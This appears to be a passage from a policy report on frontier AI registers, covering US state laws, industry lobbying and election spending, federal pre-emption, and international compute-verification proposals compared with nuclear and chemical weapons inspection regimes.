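Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so his objection to regulating by size doesn't explain why he accepted it. SB 53 imposed no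 duties on operators of computing clusters and required no audits, which made it much easier for companies to accept.

There is also an innocent explanation. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice, and their report recommended starting with transparency. That doesn't rule out industry influence, but Carpenter's test should count outside advice like this as evidence against capture.

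One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to raise the EU AI Act's compute thresholds and widen its exemption for open-source models. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it.

The AI Act left many details of its rules for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from hundreds of organisations, but model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Providers had relevant knowledge because they would have to carry out the code, but publishing full minutes of the workshops would have made it easier to judge how they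 used this access.

The code kept the provision that matters most for a register, under which companies that sign the transparency chapter record each model's training compute in a standard form that the AI Office can request. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most other large American developers signed, so the companies didn't all want the same thing from the code.

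### Money in the 2026 elections

Direct lobbying by AI developers grew quickly from a small base. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Election spending in 2026 was far larger, and much of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

Two networks did most of the political spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of state ones. It had $125 million from donors including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation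 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them had safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

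Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, was Leading the Future's most prominent target. The group spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, more than three-quarters of what New York has budgeted for DIGIT's computer systems and compliance team. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other legislators may hesitate to sponsor a bill that could bring a similar advertising campaign against them.

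The campaign against him also had downsides for the industry. Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Donations don't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a network that wants no new law has an easier job than one that wants to pass a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a minority can block them.

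### Federal moves to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing federal ones. An early proposal would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years without setting comparable federal rules. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state rules.

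Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that none of these moves had the force of a statute by late November. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. But a state can change its law in response to a threat before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026 while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were still pending, and EPIC said the new version lacked many important safety and testing requirements.

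The main proposal in Congress has become more favorable to the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

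Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois's audits are an obvious target. New York's incident reports and summaries on internal use might be at risk too, though it isn't clear whether duties already enacted would count as "new". Registration isn't one of the three areas, so New York might keep its register but lose much of the information that makes it useful.

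On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill that would set a floor, leaving stronger state laws in force. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. That makes a broad override of state laws less likely, but Democrats would still need four more senators to reach 60 votes for any bill, and Trump could veto it.

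### The companies' own case

Companies argue that following many different state laws costs money without making anyone safer. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that one national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

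The count of 1,134 bills greatly overstates how many differing state rules affect registers of frontier developers, because many of the bills concern other matters, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination. New York and California use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can largely tell from its status in one state whether it is covered in the other. The reporting deadlines differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but a company could satisfy both by meeting the shorter one.

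The companies have a better argument about competence. Chips, models and customers cross state lines, and a federal agency could hire more specialists than DIGIT and get help from the intelligence services. McKernon and colleagues also wanted a national registry. Congress therefore has good reason to create one and then decide which state duties have become unnecessary, but not to cancel state registers first, as the ten-year ban would have done.

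Companies also object to vague legal standards. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, a developer would have had to judge whether a release created an "unreasonable risk" and could have been fined $10 million if a court later disagreed. Legislators could have kept the ban on such releases and made it easier to follow by listing the tests a developer must run.

### Do large companies weaken registers or welcome them?

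Critics of the industry make two accusations that pull in opposite directions. One is that large companies weaken registers:

1. A register with real checks costs large developers money, time and secrecy.
2. They can spend more on persuasion than the people whom the checks would protect.
3. Legislators and governors give way.
4. So registers end up weaker than the public interest requires.

The first premise is true of audits and inspections, but hardly of a list of names and addresses. The second was true of lobbyists in 2023, but less so of election spending in 2026, when the network favouring more oversight spent more. Whether the third is true varies by state. New York dropped its audit, while Illinois adopted one, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

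The opposite accusation is Stigler's, that established companies welcome regulation because it burdens their rivals:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company and a small one.
2. So it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.
3. Large companies understand this and support the rules for that reason.
4. So a register protects them from competition.

New York's revenue threshold removes most of the burden on small companies. A developer with revenue of $499 million owes nothing towards the register. On the earlier assumptions, one just above $500 million would pay about $1.04 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of its revenue, compared with 0.005 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. But $1.04 million is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $140 million that a run of 10^26 operations would cost, so a developer that can afford such a run can also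 afford to register.

The argument that compliance costs burden smaller companies more becomes stronger as the duties grow. If audits, safety staff and reporting cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on them, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. Legislators could reduce this difference by phasing in the more expensive duties as revenue grows, instead of imposing them all at one threshold.

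Support for particular laws is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it with agreed amendments, and both also asked for a federal law. According to the New York State Senate's findings in the final text, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the act required little new from them in that respect and made other companies do the same. A former congressional staffer had described this to Wei and colleagues as a motive for supporting regulation. But OpenAI and Anthropic may also have thought the rules sensible, or preferred them to stricter ones.

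Anthropic's donations of about $40 million are stronger evidence that it wants more regulation than a statement of support would be. They fit Stigler's account if Anthropic expects stricter rules to hurt its rivals more, but they also fit a sincere belief that AI needs more oversight. They don't fit the idea that every large developer works to weaken the rules. Brockman's donations to the other side show how much the leaders of similar companies can disagree about regulation.

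The White House accord of 29 September 2026 supports the accusation that AI companies want to avoid binding audits more than the accusation that they want regulation to hold back smaller rivals. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. The accord doesn't bind smaller rivals, so it wouldn't hold them back. It might help the companies avoid binding audits, because they could tell legislators that a law was no longer necessary. They may also have signed simply out of politeness, because the president asked them to.

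On this evidence, large developers mostly accept a register of information they already publish, but resist duties that would let someone check it. Both accusations are partly right, because a company can support a register while opposing audits. Anthropic is a partial exception, though it supported SB 1047 only after amendments.

DIGIT's rules could provide a clearer test of industry influence. The office could require each registrant to state its training compute, which developers must calculate anyway to know whether the act covers them. This would cost almost nothing, so the burden on smaller companies would be a poor reason to oppose it. The only remaining objection would be secrecy, which DIGIT could address by keeping the figure confidential. DIGIT should also publish every comment on the draft and a list of its meetings with registrants, so that outsiders can compare what each company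 asked for with what DIGIT changed. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* similarly calls for binding rules on contacts between government and industry.

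## Registries that cross national borders

A developer can avoid one country's register by training its models in another. The software company in the earlier example could rent its 100,000 chips abroad, and if its engineers and customers were abroad too, New York's law would not apply to it. Countries could close this gap by agreeing on common rules and checking one another's declarations. But governments would then be among the registrants, and no outside body could use a subpoena to check what they declared.

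New York can sue a company without its consent, but no international court has automatic jurisdiction over national governments. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both governments have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Inspectors also need a government's consent to enter its country. A treaty can provide that consent in advance, but the government can still change its mind and refuse them entry.

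The most powerful members of an international registry may also be the most likely to break its rules. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that those in the United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing power and those in China 15 per cent. These two countries could most easily fit a secret training run into their existing data centres and could best withstand a penalty.

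States, though, are more like the villagers of Törbel than AI companies are, in that they have their own reason to watch their neighbours. If a model trained in one country damages hospitals or power grids in another, the second government has to deal with the consequences.

### Notice before a training run

The UN Secretary-General's panel of independent scientists described the simplest international scheme in a 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It would work like this:

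1. Before training a highly capable model, the developer notifies its own government or an international body that states have chosen.
2. The compute provider checks the notice before giving the developer access to a large cluster.
3. If states want a licensing system, providers serve only certified developers from participating countries.

The provider checks for the notice and refuses the developer chips if it is missing. This sanction takes effect before any harm occurs, which few fines do. But the brief doesn't say who would hear an appeal from a developer wrongly refused, and it sets no penalty for a government that tells its providers to ignore the rule. It leaves the political difficulties aside.

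A provider in a participating country would ask the software company for its notice before training begins. The company could then try a provider in a country outside the scheme. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recognises that developers can escape checks based on chip location by using foreign data centres. A state laboratory with its own data centre would have no outside provider that could refuse it service.

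The board also suggests that rival states jointly build and guard neutral data centres for sensitive work, such as testing one another's models. Experts disagree widely about whether rivals could use special hardware to check on one another, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Checking declared and hidden computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder case, a state determined to hide a violation. Inspectors would first check what the state has declared, including whether a model came from the reported code and data and whether its test results are genuine. They would then look for undeclared computing in known or secret data centres. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

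Six kinds of evidence would support this work: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three depend on people and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

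Using several sources helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.6^3 = 0.78

A state that confined the project to a few loyal officers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real figure would probably be lower.

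In this scheme, states check one another using equipment that both sides have examined. A mismatch between a state's declaration and the measurements would lead to a challenge. Refusing to cooperate could count as a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. Baker and colleagues don't set a scale of penalties. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown of chips, which some of the equipment could carry out.

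That safeguard would stop one government from switching off a rival's data centres on its own. But if the accused state must also approve sanctions, it can block any against itself. The agreement would have to exclude the accused state from the vote, which a powerful state might not accept.

### A treaty with a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore goes well beyond registration. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which the example cluster would reach in about seven hours. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five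 years to reach the training limit.

A new technical body would track the chips and inspect the facilities. A member that suspected a violation, perhaps from its own intelligence gathering, could request a challenge inspection. Sanctions would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage or destroy another country's AI hardware.

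In an emergency, then, each member would judge the evidence for itself. This avoids a veto but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In the earlier monitoring example, only about 15 per cent of alarms were true. A government that attacked on evidence that weak would usually hit an innocent site, and the owner might fight back.

The draft describes its thresholds as guesses and leaves many details for governments to negotiate separately, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case for a closely related treaty text and points out that the proponents support their claims about the danger much more fully than their claims that a treaty is the remedy or that it should be enacted now. The criticism is fair, because a much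 milder agreement on notices and inspections might remove some of the same risk.

Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties have been in force long enough to show what happens when a state's declaration looks false.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

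States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors count, measure and sample it. If the results don't match the declaration, the agency asks for an explanation and can request a special inspection of other sites. Its 35-country board of governors can then find the country in breach and report it to the Security Council, the only body that can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

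In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took wipe samples from its equipment and found signs of several separations in different years. They could date the separations because some of the plutonium slowly decays into americium, and the ratio of the two shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites.

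The case then moved through the IAEA's procedure:

- On 9 February 1993, the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of the two sites.
- On 25 February, the board gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in.
- On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.
- On 1 April, the board reported it to the Security Council.
- On 8 April, the council expressed concern in a statement by its president and encouraged the agency to keep talking to North Korea.
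- On 11 May, the council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to comply, but imposed no sanctions.

The resolution came 91 days after Blix's request, so the software company's 87-day training run would already have ended. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States, and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

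The inspectors did well to catch a false declaration within months. Enforcement failed afterwards, when a state refused access and the council could not agree on strong measures. An AI agreement that relied on the same council would do worse against the countries that matter most, because the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any sanction against themselves.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

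The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives an accused state much less time. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's 41-member executive council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive. Doing so takes a three-quarters majority, so a few allies of the accused can't block an inspection.

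Inspectors should get inside the site no later than 108 hours after they arrive in the country. The host may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or switching off computers. If the inspectors find a violation, members can suspend the state's rights in the organisation and refer serious cases to the UN. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons.

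In principle this is fast enough for a large training run, since the example cluster would complete only about 5 per cent of its 87 days' work in 108 hours. But no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, despite many accusations. A government that requests one may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it can expect a similar request in return. An inspection that finds nothing would also embarrass the accuser and make the accused look innocent.

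A compute agreement could avoid some of this by having its technical staff choose declared sites at random for frequent visits, so that a visit implies no accusation. Members could save challenges for undeclared sites. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What triggers a challenge | Sanction | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Compute providers | A missing notice | No access to chips | Nobody named |
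| Baker and colleagues | States, with equipment both sides trust | A mismatch, a tip or a refusal | Left to the agreement | Several parties together |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A new technical body | A member's suspicion | From trade restrictions to destroying hardware | The coalition, or one member in an emergency |
| IAEA | Its own inspectors | An unexplained mismatch | Whatever the Security Council agrees | The board, then the Security Council |
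| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its organisation's inspectors | Any member's request | Loss of rights; referral to the UN | The member states |

### How chips differ from plutonium

The nuclear comparison works best for supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Inspectors could count chips as they left a few factories, much as the IAEA tracks material from enrichment plants. Large clusters, like reactors, also need buildings and power supplies that satellites can detect.

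The comparison is weaker once the chips are running. Plutonium left traces that revealed North Korea's past work two years later, but there is no record of a chip's past calculations unless somebody made one at the time. Inspectors would have to rely on logs that the state may have altered, or on tamper-resistant devices installed beforehand.

Model weights are also much easier to move than plutonium. A model with 800 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in about 21 minutes. Inspectors who arrived within 108 hours would still find the building and the chips, but the weights might already be gone.

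Members of an international compute registry would have to keep renegotiating the threshold for a dangerous amount of compute, because the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls every year. The IAEA, by contrast, has long used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount that a country needs for a bomb.

The hardest difference to overcome is probably political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises decide which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agreement on those terms would require full inspections in nearly every country except those training the largest models. To avoid this, the United States and China would have to accept closer inspection than either has accepted for its nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow show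 that rivals can sometimes agree to inspect each other.

### Withholding chips as a sanction

Since the Security Council is unlikely to punish its strongest members, the penalty proposed for a country that breaks the rules is often to stop supplying it with chips. This would be a serious penalty for a country that is building its first large data centres and can't make its own chips.

An export ban would affect a country less if it already has plenty of chips, because the ban doesn't switch off those in its data centres. It would slow the country's growth over several years, too slowly to stop a training run.

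A sanction also deters a state only if it takes away something the state would have kept by complying. The United States already restricts chip sales to China regardless of how safely China develops AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to withhold a chip that China hardly orders gives Washington little extra influence.

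The restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips. President Trump has made this point, saying that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right and China comes to depend on US chips, the threat of a complete ban could still matter for a while.

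A deeper objection is that the country controlling the supply would be judging its own companies' competitors. If American officials decided whether China had made a false declaration, American AI companies would gain from a finding that it had. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms using data centres there. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. A Malaysian cloud company would need permission that an American rival in the same city might not.

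The US government can reply that it is protecting its security and has the right to decide where its technology goes. That reasonably defends an export policy, but it wouldn't persuade other countries that a finding against a rival was impartial. China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

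A fairer arrangement would have an independent technical panel, rather than the supplying countries, decide whether a declaration was false. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would promise in advance to stop supplies if the panel found a false declaration, and to keep selling if it didn't. The promise to keep selling is important because it gives buyers something to lose.

The IAEA does something similar on a small scale. It owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that countries in good standing can buy from if their normal supply fails. Baker and colleagues think a comparable bargain on chips is possible, since verifying how buyers use them could let exporters relax some blanket bans and earn more. But American governments would have to give up some control over a rival's progress, which they have so far been unwilling to do.

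### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

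The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

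Trump announced the next day that the United States and China would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. China's published account is more cautious. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

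Nothing announced so far would make the United States or China declare a training run. Their planned incident channel comes closest to a shared register. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

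The United States has no general federal reporting duty of this kind, and New York's narrower rule might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. The US government could therefore promise to warn the Chinese government about an incident that no American law required the company involved to report.

### The push for a wider agreement

On 22 September, Canada, Germany and 18 other countries called on UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The same day, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). Two days later, the European Council published a speech in which its president, António Costa, asked that the UN have a "central role" in setting global standards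 (The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026)).

The European Union renewed its efforts after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. It is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk, who summarises a *Financial Times* report. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Trump remains president, and a treaty would need his government's signature and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

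Canada has the most specific proposal for an institution, a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Canada wants to model it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations that it can't compel its members to follow. On 3 December Solomon called the matter urgent but did not say whether the board would go ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

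A board without power over its members could compare compute declarations from willing countries. It could start without the US government, because American developers that sell their largest models in Europe must already notify the European Commission. The Commission now has to protect any of those figures that are trade secrets, so EU law would have to let it share them with the board. The notifications wouldn't cover Chinese or American laboratories that keep their models out of the European market.
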